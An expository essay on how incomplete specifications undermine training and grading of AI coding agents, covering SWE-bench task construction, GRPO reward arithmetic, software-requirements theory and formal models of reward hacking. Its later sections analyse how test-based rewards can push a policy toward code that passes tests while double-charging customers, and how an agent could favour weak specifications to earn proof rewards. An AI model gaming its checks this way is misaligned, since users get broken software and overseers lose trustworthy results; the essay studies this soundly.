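# Incomplete specifications and missing ground truth in training and evaluating AI coding systems

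## How coding systems are trained and graded

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps until it submits a change to a piece of software. The people who build these agents need to score that change to compare agents and train new ones. They mostly use tests, which are small programs that run the software and check whether it behaves as expected. Tests take few resources to run and need no human judge. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and people want many things from software that they never write down. The open problem is how to train and grade agents on these unwritten requirements.

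### One request, three missing requirements

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of incomplete instructions with the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells a coding agent, "Add a retry module to pay again." The request is sensible, and an agent can follow it literally by resending every payment that times out. But the shop's request logs show that most timed-out payments had already gone through and only the response was lost. Resending them would charge those customers twice.

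A requirement is a condition that finished software must meet to serve its purpose, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A specification is the written statement of requirements that a developer or an agent receives. In the case that Liu and colleagues describe, the specification is one sentence long and the main problem is the double charge. With two small additions, the case shows three ways a requirement can be missing.

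Suppose the owner wants at most three retries but didn't say so. This is an *unstated* requirement, which an agent could learn by asking her. The rule that the shop must charge each order exactly once is an *undiscovered* requirement. The owner doesn't know that the retry module puts it at risk, so asking her may not help, but an agent can find the problem by reading the logs. If nobody at the shop has considered whether to tell customers about the failed first attempt, that requirement is *undecided*. It has no right answer until somebody chooses one, so an agent can't find the answer by reading the logs or asking the owner what she already had in mind.

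The difference matters for grading because a grader needs ground truth, an accepted correct answer to compare an output with. The ground truth for the number of retries is in the owner's head, and the ground truth for the single charge is in the project's records. There is no ground truth yet for the message to customers.

### How a repository task is built

Researchers usually build tasks for coding agents from changes that programmers made in the past. On GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A developer can respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers may accept and merge.

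Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests twice, without the developer's fix and with it, and threw out every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, along with those that crashed on installation or at run time. This left 2,294 tasks. Each has five parts:

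- the issue text, 195 words long on average
- the starting code, which is the whole project as it stood before the fix (438,000 lines on average)
- the reference patch, also called the gold patch: the human-written change that the project accepted, with about 33 edited lines on average
- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the starting code and must pass afterwards
- tests of existing behaviour, which must keep passing (the median task has 51)

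The agent gets the issue text and the starting code. It doesn't see the reference patch or the tests that will grade its work, called hidden tests. When the agent finishes, the grading program applies the agent's patch to the project and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if all of them pass. The agent's patch doesn't have to resemble the reference patch.

Only 40% of the tasks in SWE-bench have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the other 60%, a single test checks whether the agent solved the problem in the issue, and the rest of the suite checks only that the agent didn't break anything else.

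If the payment case were turned into a task of this kind, the hidden tests would come from the developer who fixed the checkout. If that developer had noticed the double charges and written a test for them, an agent that followed only the request would fail for missing a requirement it was never given. If the developer had not noticed, an agent that charges customers twice would pass. Audits have found many hidden tests that check for more than the request states, and many that pass code that does not do what the user needs.

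*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) addresses over-strict tests by hand. Each task starts from two consecutive saved versions of a project. The differences in the test files become the hidden tests, and all the other differences become the reference patch. Human experts then rewrite the issue and add a list of requirements grounded in the tests. Where necessary, they also name the functions and classes that the tests call, because a correct solution with a differently named function would otherwise fail. Reviewers also remove tests that are unrelated to the task description or too broad.

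Adding these requirements is reasonable, because a failure should mean that the agent could not do the work, and an agent that guessed a name wrong may well have been able to. The drawback, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the benchmark tests models "after being given significant details (rather than their ability to resolve ambiguity)". They note that real tasks can be under-specified and call the setting without the added requirements potentially interesting. In their format, the payment request would already include the sentence about charging each order once, provided that a test checked for it.

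The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists later benchmarks that extend the basic recipe to other programming languages, issues with images and whole new features. Much of the construction is now automated. The pipeline in *SWE-Factory* (2025) turned 671 issues into 269 valid tasks at an average cost of $0.045 each. At that price a laboratory can produce training tasks in bulk, but the price does not include having a person check each issue for missing information.

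### The training loop

Researchers use repository tasks to train models as well as grade them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. When an automatic check such as a test suite provides the score, they call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

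Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, lay out the loop for an agent that works in many steps:

1. The training program picks a set of tasks and has the current policy attempt each one ten times. An attempt is a full working session, in which the agent reads the issue, runs shell commands, looks at their output, edits files and finally submits. The policy draws its words at random from the probabilities it has learned, so the ten sessions differ.
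2. The tests run on each final patch. The reward is 1 if the patch passes them and 0 if not, and nothing the agent did along the way earns anything by itself. Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty once a session exceeds a set number of steps. The penalty grows until a passing session that uses up the whole allowance ends with a reward of zero.
3. The program compares each reward with the average of the ten.
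4. It adjusts the model so that the words of above-average attempts become more probable and the words of below-average attempts less so, with a cap on how hard one update can push. Then it starts again with the updated policy.

The comparison with the group average follows a formula from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the method under the name of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO:

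A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the rewards in the same group. The result, A, is called the advantage, and it measures how many standard deviations an attempt scored above or below the average for attempts at the same task. Earlier methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. Using the group average instead saves a lot of memory and computation. *OR Else* (2026) explains that, in practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

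With a pass-or-fail reward, if three of ten attempts pass, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.5 and each failing one about −0.65. If only one passes, its advantage rises to 3. The formula thus strongly reinforces a rare success and penalizes a rare failure just as strongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the small standard deviation of groups that nearly all pass or nearly all fail. If all ten attempts pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the policy can learn nothing from the group, and Golubev and colleagues drop it.

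The number of attempts per task varies between training recipes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes batches of 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each, while *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work that uses one attempt per task. Successes become rare on long tasks because one small error can spoil a whole session, so the method in *SPROUT* (2026) restarts attempts from saved intermediate points. Standard GRPO is still the baseline in that work.

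When the tests leave out a requirement, the training loop doesn't reward attempts for meeting it. Suppose the hidden tests for the payment case check only that the module retries after a timeout, and six of ten attempts pass. Two of the six look up the order in the payment records before they charge again. The other four charge the customer twice. All six receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of about 0.8, so the update reinforces each careless attempt as much as each careful one, and there are twice as many careless ones. A penalty on long sessions could put the careful attempts at a disadvantage, because reading the records takes extra steps.

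Every word of an attempt gets the same advantage. A lookup that prevented a customer from being charged twice gets as much credit as pointless browsing through the file tree in the same session.

### Where rewards come from

A verifier is any procedure that scores an output, such as a test suite. The score is a proxy reward, a computable stand-in for what the user wants. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high proxy reward without doing what the designers meant to measure. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers and found that software's competing goals, such as correctness, security, speed and readability, are hard to capture in one score.

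Work on coding agents repeatedly uses six sources of reward. The first is whether a patch passes tests, which Masud and colleagues consider the most faithful signal for repository tasks wherever tests are available. The second is the patch's similarity to a reference patch. The third is a rubric, a written checklist that a person or model uses to grade the work. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model apply human-designed rubrics to whole sessions and used the grades to select training examples. The fourth is a model's judgement without a checklist. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model being trained compare pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result. The fifth is human ratings, in which people score outputs or choose between them. Developers commonly use these ratings to train a reward model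 that predicts how people would judge new outputs. The sixth is what users do with the agent's work in real projects. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), this signal so far comes mostly from old interaction logs.

Similarity is the only source in this list that needs neither a running program nor a judge. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) chose it in *SWE-RL* because running real projects takes substantial resources and most past changes have no ready environment to run in. They gathered GitHub pull requests from 2015 to August 2024, about 11 million after filtering, and drew their training tasks from the bug fixes with a linked issue. The model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, received the issue and the full text of the relevant files and wrote a patch in a single response. A wrongly formatted answer earned −1. Any other answer earned a score between 0 and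 1 from a standard Python routine that compares two texts. Each training update used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems.

The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked. That was a strong result for an open model of its size in February 2025, though most top models had passed 70% by the time of Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The score was partly due to repeated attempts, since the system wrote 500 candidate patches per issue and used tests it had generated to help pick one. In another comparison, each model got the right files and a single try. The reinforcement-trained model repaired 34.8% of the issues, a model trained on worked examples 29.6%, and the original Llama 5.4%. The original model got the answer format right only 12% of the time, so the five-point gap between the two trained models better measures what the similarity reward added.

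Wei and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, with 1 for an exact match with the reference patch and 0 for anything else. The average reward was still close to zero when training ended, because real patches vary too much. One issue has many acceptable fixes, and the reference patch is just the one the project merged. Wei and colleagues concede that even the softer similarity score may keep the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

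A reference patch can still help when a request is incomplete, because it may meet requirements the request left out. If the developer who repaired the checkout had made the code check the payment records first, a similarity reward would give some credit for doing the same, even if the issue never mentioned double charges and no test covered them. The credit would be small, because omitting two crucial lines of a thirty-line patch lowers similarity only slightly. Preventing double charges by another sound method could lower it more. For the message to customers, whichever choice the developer made would count as the right one.

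### Three readings of the question

Whether reinforcement learning can cope with a goal that is only partly written down depends on what one means by it.

On one reading, no reward reflects the goal at all. If attempts that charge once and attempts that charge twice always score the same, the advantage formula doesn't favor either. Any improvement would have to come from the model's existing behavior, or because careful attempts happened to pass the tests more often. Most of this can be derived without running an experiment.

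Another case is a goal that nobody wrote down but that can be inferred from evidence, such as the shop's logs, the owner's answers to questions, a reviewer's low rating or many refund requests. Somebody could turn the logs into a hidden test that replays old timeouts and counts the charges, which would give the loop something to optimise. The difficulty is then inferring the goal correctly, because the loop will optimise for a wrong guess as hard as for a right one. If a requirement is still undecided, evidence can at best indicate what most shops do, not what this shop will choose.

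The remaining question is whether training on well-specified tasks also helps with badly specified ones. It matters because training sets consist so heavily of clear tasks. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249. Among those they removed were tasks with unclear issue descriptions and tasks in which the agent would have had to guess the names that the tests expected. This filtering makes the reward more reliable, but the policy then practises mostly on requests that it can follow as written. To handle the payment request, an agent has to suspect that something is missing and open the logs without being told to. Only an experiment that gives the same agent the same task with and without the full specification can measure how much of its skill it retains when details are missing.

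## Why software requirements are incomplete before the software exists

An experiment that withholds part of a specification needs a complete one to begin with. For a lot of software, no complete specification exists when work begins, and software engineers were debating why decades before language models wrote code. Some wanted clients and analysts to finish the specification before anyone started programming. Others replied that people discover some requirements only by building or using the software. If the second group is right, better-written requests would give a coding agent more of the requirements but not all of them.

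### Deciding what to build

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of programming into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as slow machines and awkward languages. Essential difficulties lie in the ideas themselves: which data a program keeps, how the data relate to each other, and what should happen in each case. High-level programming languages had made programmers perhaps five times as productive, mostly by removing accidental work, and Brooks asked how much accidental work remained.

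Reducing accidental work can raise productivity only so far. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, a tool that eliminates it cuts the project's time to 1 − *a* of what it was, so productivity rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a*). At *a* = 1/2 the factor is 2. A tenfold gain needs *a* = 9/10, and Brooks doubted that the share was that high, though he didn't measure it. The same limit applies to coding agents, because an agent that writes code instantly doesn't by itself save the hours that people spend working out what the code should do.

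Brooks considered deciding what to build the hardest part of building a system. Clients, he wrote, "do not know what they want". They usually don't know which questions need an answer, and they have almost never thought about the problem in the necessary detail. Even a client who asks for a copy of the old paper-based process doesn't want exactly that. Brooks argued that even with engineers' help, clients cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly before they have tried some versions of it.

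Brooks's phrase about clients covers two situations that differ for grading purposes. A shop owner who has never considered what to tell customers after a failed payment has an undecided requirement, which fits his point about unasked questions well. An owner who doesn't know that a payment can go through while the response gets lost has an undiscovered requirement. That case fits another part of his essay, on what he calls conformity. Much of a program's complexity comes from having to fit other systems, which different people designed at different times with no common principle. Someone has to check how a payment provider behaves, because it can't be worked out from what the shop wants. The essay is less useful for unstated requirements, such as the limit of three retries, which the owner could have written down.

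Brooks's remedy was to build a prototype early, let the client try it and revise the requirements. Coding agents could make prototypes much less work to build, so a client could try several working versions of an idea before choosing one. But the prototypes Brooks describes perform only the main functions and typically don't try to handle exceptions such as timeouts, so the owner could approve a prototype of the checkout without learning about the double charges.

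### How building changes the specification

Brooks's clients learn what they want by trying a program, but programmers can also change what a program is supposed to do while they write it. Swartout and Balzer (1982) made this point in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, arguing against the advice to complete the specification first. Sometimes the available technology forces a change. Their example is a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes items at the same end. If a programmer stores the stack in an array, a fixed-size block of memory, this may limit how many items the stack can hold, even though the specification set no limit.

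It takes only one line of algebra to see what this does to a specification. For an unlimited stack, adding an item ("push") and then removing it ("pop") gives back the original stack. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey of how testers decide whether an output is correct, reproduce a version of this rule for a stack that can fill up:

Pop(Push(S, I)) = Pop(S) if Depth(S) = Limit, and S otherwise

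Here S is the stack and I is the new item. A program that discards new items once the stack is full satisfies the rule. So does a program that overwrites the top item with the new one, because the next pop removes the new item and leaves everything that was below the old top. If the stack holds edits a user can undo, the first program loses the latest edit and the second loses the one before it. The rule alone doesn't settle which program meets the user's requirements. The user has probably never considered the question, which came up only because a programmer chose to implement the stack as an array.

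Implementation can also add to a specification. In the other example from Swartout and Balzer, a programmer who needs a search command for a text editor reuses an existing pattern-matching routine. The routine happens to support wild cards (symbols that stand for any text), so the search command now supports them too.

In a task built from a past change, a hidden test might use a wild card, and an agent that wrote an ordinary search would fail it. Deng and colleagues' approach in *SWE-Bench Pro* would add wild cards to the task description. That would make the test fair, but it would also present a by-product of one implementation as something the user wanted from the start. Swartout and Balzer's examples show that such requirements exist, but not how common they are.

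### Programs that change the world they serve

Some programs can be specified completely. Lehman's *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) calls these S-programs. The specification formally defines what the program must do, as it could for a program that sorts a list of numbers. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) explains that P-programs address problems that people may be able to state precisely, but their solutions can only approximate the real world. E-programs, such as a shop's checkout software, carry out a human or social activity.

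An E-program is distinctive because using it changes the activity it serves. Adrian Colyer (2020), in a summary with the same title as Lehman's paper, quotes Lehman as saying that such a program has "become a part of the world it models". Once the checkout retries payments automatically, some customers may stop pressing the button a second time, while others may find two charges on their statement and call their bank. The shop may then have a new need for a way to reverse duplicate charges. Nobody could have recorded that requirement as a fact about the shop in interviews before the release, because the release helped create it.

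Lehman pointed out that about 70% of US spending on programs in 1977 went to maintenance and about 30% to development. He counted every change after the first version as maintenance, including bug repairs and adaptations to new circumstances, so the figure doesn't measure how many requirements were missing at the start. It does suggest that the first version was usually far from the end of the work. Lehman also proposed general laws about how programs grow. A reader of Colyer's summary objects that the data behind these laws were tiny, but the division of programs into three types doesn't depend on them.

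Written specifications don't seem to keep up with these changes. Barr and colleagues say that practitioners seldom write specifications, and that existing ones quickly go out of date. A hidden test can also go out of date, because it records what a project accepted when it merged a change. A model trained on that test years later learns to satisfy a decision the project may have since reversed.

### Knowledge that no document holds

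Programmers, like clients, leave things out. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that they know things about their own program that they don't, and in part can't, write down. He called this knowledge a theory, using the term as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did. In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone with the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is written that way, and how best to fit a new demand into the design. Naur considered this theory the main product of programming and treated the documents as secondary.

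His main case concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation, written design discussions and group A's personal advice. When group B proposed ways to add the new features, group A instantly saw that several of the major proposals ignored facilities already built into the compiler and added patches that would have destroyed much of its power and simplicity. Group A suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

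In a second case, programmers who installed and repaired a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines had worked on it full time for years. They relied on their memory and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites that used the system had its documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the first group easily resolved.

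Naur concluded that rebuilding the theory of a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Two cases without a comparison group can't support so strong a claim. Group B may have been less experienced or in more of a hurry. The documentation also discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked. So group B's case shows skilled people failing to make good use of documentation, which is a different problem from knowledge that can't be written down.

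Naur based his stronger claim, that programmers can't write down their theory of a program, on a philosophical argument. Fitting a change into a program requires seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and he argued that such resemblances, like the resemblance between two faces, can't be reduced to criteria. Software has since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing out the criteria. So even if Naur was right, a model could still learn some of the programmers' theory, for instance from changes that maintainers accepted or rejected.

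Naur also noted that programmers can often make the same modification in many ways that all behave correctly, though some fit the design and others damage it. Tests of behaviour would give them all the same reward. For group A, the rule that an extension should use the existing facilities was an unstated requirement, and its members could recognise a violation even if they might not have listed the rule beforehand. Group B had not discovered the rule, although they had the relevant documentation.

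### The test oracle problem

A tester who can run a finished program on any input still needs to know what the correct output is. A test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, and the test oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. According to a survey by Barr and colleagues, researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the choice of test inputs, but none of those advances let testers determine whether the resulting outputs were right. In some cases no one can know the correct output directly. Elaine Weyuker, in 1982 work that the survey quotes, described programs written "in order to determine the answer in the first place".

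The survey makes this precise. An oracle D looks at a record *a* of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. For some records it may give no answer. The ground truth G is an imaginary oracle that always gives an answer and is always right. Then:

- D is *sound* if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), so everything it accepts is correct
- D is *complete* if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), so it accepts everything correct

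A hidden test that checks only whether the checkout retries is unsound, because it accepts code that charges customers twice. A test that requires a function name the agent couldn't have known is incomplete, because it rejects code that works. Barr and colleagues state that a test oracle can't in general be both sound and complete, and that nobody can know the ground truth, G, except in trivial cases.

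Undecided requirements cause a deeper difficulty because the definition of G assumes that every record has a right answer, and the message to customers doesn't have one yet. Barr and colleagues allow for the view that correctness is a person's subjective assessment. On that view, the shop owner creates the ground truth by choosing a message, and another owner could create a different one.

The survey covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorts them by where the judgement comes from. The last column of the table below shows how each kind of judgement applies to the double charge.

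| Kind of oracle | Source of the judgement | Publications | Does it catch the double charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification | 317 | Only if the specification covers it |
| Derived | Other versions of the program, its documents or its past runs | 245 | Only if one of these reflects the single-charge rule |
| Implicit | Faults that are obvious in almost any program, such as a crash | 76 | No, the program runs normally |
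| No automated oracle | A person, with methods to reduce the work | 56 | Only if the person notices |

The largest group of papers deals with programs that have a formal specification. But according to the survey, most testers in industry have neither a formal specification nor an automated substitute.

One derived oracle is a second version of the program, written by an independent team. When the two versions produce different results, at least one is wrong. But if both teams work from the owner's one-sentence request, both may write programs that resend every payment that times out, and matching results would then be weak evidence that either program is correct.

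### Testing without knowing the answer

Metamorphic testing, another derived oracle, needs only one version. The tester doesn't have to know the correct output for any input, just a relation that must hold between outputs. For angles in radians, one such relation is

sin(x) = sin(π − x)

Suppose a programmer computes the sine as x − x³/6, which is accurate for small angles. A tester with no table of sines can still check the program, because sin(x) = sin(π − x). The program returns 0.833 for x = 1 and 0.505 for x = π − 1, about 2.142. These outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong. (Both are, since the correct value is about 0.841.) The same check catches a program that mistakes radians for degrees, which returns about 0.017 and 0.037 for these inputs.

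Passing the test is much weaker evidence. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies the relation, as do programs that compute 2 sin(x) or sin(3x). Adding a second relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, rules out the constant 0 and 2 sin(x), but sin(3x) still passes.

The relation also can't determine what the user wanted. If the user meant to enter angles in degrees, the right relation has 180 in place of π, and a tester who wrote π has assumed radians when the requirements didn't specify a unit. Computers round their results, so the two outputs may differ in the last digits even when the program is sound. Someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable for the program's purpose.

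For the payment case, a tester could process the same order once without a timeout and once with a lost response, and require the total charge to be the same in both runs. This would catch the double charge even if the tester didn't know the shop's prices. A checkout that never charges anyone would pass, though a separate test could catch that. The more serious limit is that metamorphic testing is good at checking a requirement only after someone has thought of it, and few people would think of this one unless they already suspected that retries might charge customers twice.

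### Proving the code correct

Formal verification is meant to give a much stronger guarantee than any set of tests. An engineer writes the specification in a mathematical language, and a program checks a proof that the code satisfies it. The specification often consists of a precondition, which must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. For the retry module, the precondition could be that the customer hasn't yet paid for the order. The postcondition could be that the charges for the order never total more than its price, and total exactly its price if the module reports success.

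A valid proof covers every sequence of timeouts that the specification allows, not just the ones somebody tested. If the proof checker works and the assumptions hold, the proof shows that the code meets the specification. This would be valuable in training, because a policy could no longer earn a reward with code that passes the tests but fails on other cases the specification covers.

Brooks considered this option in 1986 and had two main objections. The first was that verification took so much work that engineers had verified only a few substantial programs. That objection becomes much weaker if language models make proofs easy to write. The second would still hold, because "even perfect program verification can only establish that a program meets its specification." Suppose an engineer turns the owner's request into the formal rule that the module must resend a payment after every timeout,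 up to three times. An agent could write code that provably follows this rule, and the code would still charge customers twice whenever a response got lost.

Lehman had similarly argued, in a passage that Colyer quotes, that a proof about an E-program may be "formally correct but useless", and that a program that violates its specification may still serve its users well. But Lehman also claimed that engineers can always divide a P- or E-program into modules until each one is an S-program. If so, they could in principle specify and prove every module of a large system, which is an argument for verification. They would still have to decide what each module should do, and proofs about the modules wouldn't show whether the system does what the shop needs.

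Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about everything outside it. Barr and colleagues list imprecision among the main obstacles to using formal specifications as oracles, because a model may omit behaviour that matters. To prove that customers pay only once, an engineer might assume that the payment provider, which the shop's code doesn't control, ignores a second request with the same order number. If the provider processes both requests, the proof remains valid but customers pay twice. The engineer would have to check that assumption against the provider's documentation or the shop's logs.

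Writing a formal specification can still reveal missing requirements. If a module simply resends payments after a timeout, an engineer who tries to prove that it charges customers only once per purchase will get stuck, because the module can't tell whether the first payment went through. The failed proof shows exactly where someone should check the logs. This works only if the engineer thought to specify the single-charge rule, so it helps most with undiscovered requirements that somebody already partly suspects.

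If the owner knows what she wants but hasn't stated it, someone has to get the requirement from her and translate it correctly into a formula. She may not be able to read the formula well enough to notice a mistake. A proof can't settle a requirement she hasn't decided, because an agent can prove its code correct for whichever message to customers the specification contains.

An agent that writes both the specification and the proof could make the owner's decisions without her noticing. Training could make this worse. It is usually easier to prove that a program meets a specification that requires little, so rewarding only valid proofs would favour weak specifications. To prevent that, the training loop would need to score the specification separately, using evidence of what the user wants.

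## What reinforcement learning does with an incomplete objective

### Eight attempts at the payment task

Suppose a policy attempts the payment task eight times. The hidden tests check that the new module retries after a timeout, but not that the shop charges each order only once. Code that charges only once gets no extra reward for doing so. Training can still change how often the policy writes such code, because those attempts may pass the tests at a different rate than the others.

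Say that four of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantage formula gives each pass +1 and each failure −1. If two of the passing attempts and two of the failing ones charge once, then:

average advantage of charging once = (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 0

The four attempts that charge twice also average 0. The update makes passing attempts more likely but doesn't push for or against the rule.

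Now suppose that four attempts charge once and only two of them pass, while the other four all pass. This could happen if the careful attempts look up earlier payments in a database that the test setup doesn't include. Six of the eight attempts have passed, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ +0.58 and each failure −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73:

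average advantage of charging once = (0.58 + 0.58 − 1.73 − 1.73) / 4 ≈ −0.58

The attempts that charge twice average +0.58. Training therefore pushes the policy towards double charges, although no test asks for them.

A short formula covers both cases. If a share *f* of the attempts charge once and pass at rate *p*, and the others pass at rate *q*, then:

average advantage of charging once = (1 − *f*) × (*p* − *q*) / standard deviation

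So whether training pushes the model toward or away from charging once depends only on which attempts pass more often. If the pass rates in the second case were swapped, attempts that charge once would average +0.58. The swapped rates are plausible too, because an agent that reads the payment records may also learn how the project represents a timeout and write a better retry.

Even if both kinds of attempt are equally likely to pass, a group of eight will often show a difference by chance. If three of four careful attempts pass and only one of four careless ones does, the careful ones get an average advantage of +0.5. These chance differences should roughly cancel over many groups, but if they do shift the policy, the reward won't shift it back. In the second case, the policy may end up charging twice in every attempt and passing every time. All advantages are then zero, so training on this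 task stops while the policy still breaks the rule.

### When requirements compete

In the second case, the policy passed less often when it followed the rule. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when every requirement involves such a tradeoff. Its model describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources rule out having a lot of everything. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

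Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy further.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that all four start at 5, for a utility of 20. A recommender that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement raises each of these to √50, about 7.1, and drives the other two to zero. The sum it maximizes rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from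 20 to 14.1.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low. First, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that provide at least that much must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce the second condition, since each further gain in revenue is then worth less than the diversity lost to get it. The result doesn't depend on how the robot searches.

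These assumptions fit some software requirements better than others. Looking up an earlier payment takes a few lines of code, and an agent can add them without breaking the retry. A pass-or-fail reward also can't go above 1, so once an attempt passes, dropping the lookup earns no more reward and the trade-off behind the first theorem doesn't occur. The assumptions fit better when the reward keeps rising with a resource that the lookup uses, such as time. For instance, if a laboratory rewarded faster checkouts, an agent could earn more reward by leaving out the lookup.

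Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies, one of which is to make the robot keep all attributes that the proxy leaves out unchanged. With a suitable proxy, every increase in the score then benefits the person. In repository tasks, tests of existing behaviour partly enforce this, but they protect only behaviour that somebody has already written tests for.

The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot could waste resources at will, the best the person could guarantee would be zero gain, by switching it off at once. Steady improvement is possible if the robot sacrifices unmentioned attributes only to improve mentioned ones, and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The person has to keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most, and an owner who has never heard of lost responses wouldn't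 know to include the single charge.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar result for an agent with a fixed budget of effort. In their model, a quality has value w to the user and weight r in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent behaves as if the quality had weight λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)w if it doesn't. They prove that the agent puts no more effort into uncovered qualities than would be best for the user, and usually less, and they call reward hacking a "structural inevitability".

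Suppose, in their model, that two qualities have equal value but the evaluation covers only one of them. Let w = r = 1 and λ = 1/2, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then spends 80% of its effort on the covered quality and 20% on the other. The total is √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split, so the inevitable distortion reduces the user's total by about 5%. If the agent could manage only half as much effort before training and divided it evenly, the total before training was 1.0. The user is better off after training, even though the uncovered quality has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45.

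Wang and Huang measure the loss against the best possible outcome, so their proof doesn't show whether training left the user worse off than before. They also accept that work on a quality the objective covers can improve one it omits, which weakens the effect.

They respond less convincingly to the objection that a single overall score could replace the separate measurements, saying that one number covers only one dimension. If that number were the user's true total, an agent that maximised it would choose the best split. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that a single score can represent exactly the ordering that a task needs. The difficulty is finding out what the user values and measuring it.

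### Proxies that are safe to optimise

Resource limits are one reason why a higher score can go with a worse result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible at all, whatever the reason. Write J₁ for the average total reward that a policy earns under the proxy and J₂ for what it earns under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with:

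J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less (1 against 2), so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less.

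Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is no longer harmless once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. They score 0.6 and 0.5 on the proxy, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Switching from the second robot's behavior to the first's raises the proxy score by 0.1 but lowers the true value by 0.9, so the proxy is hackable.

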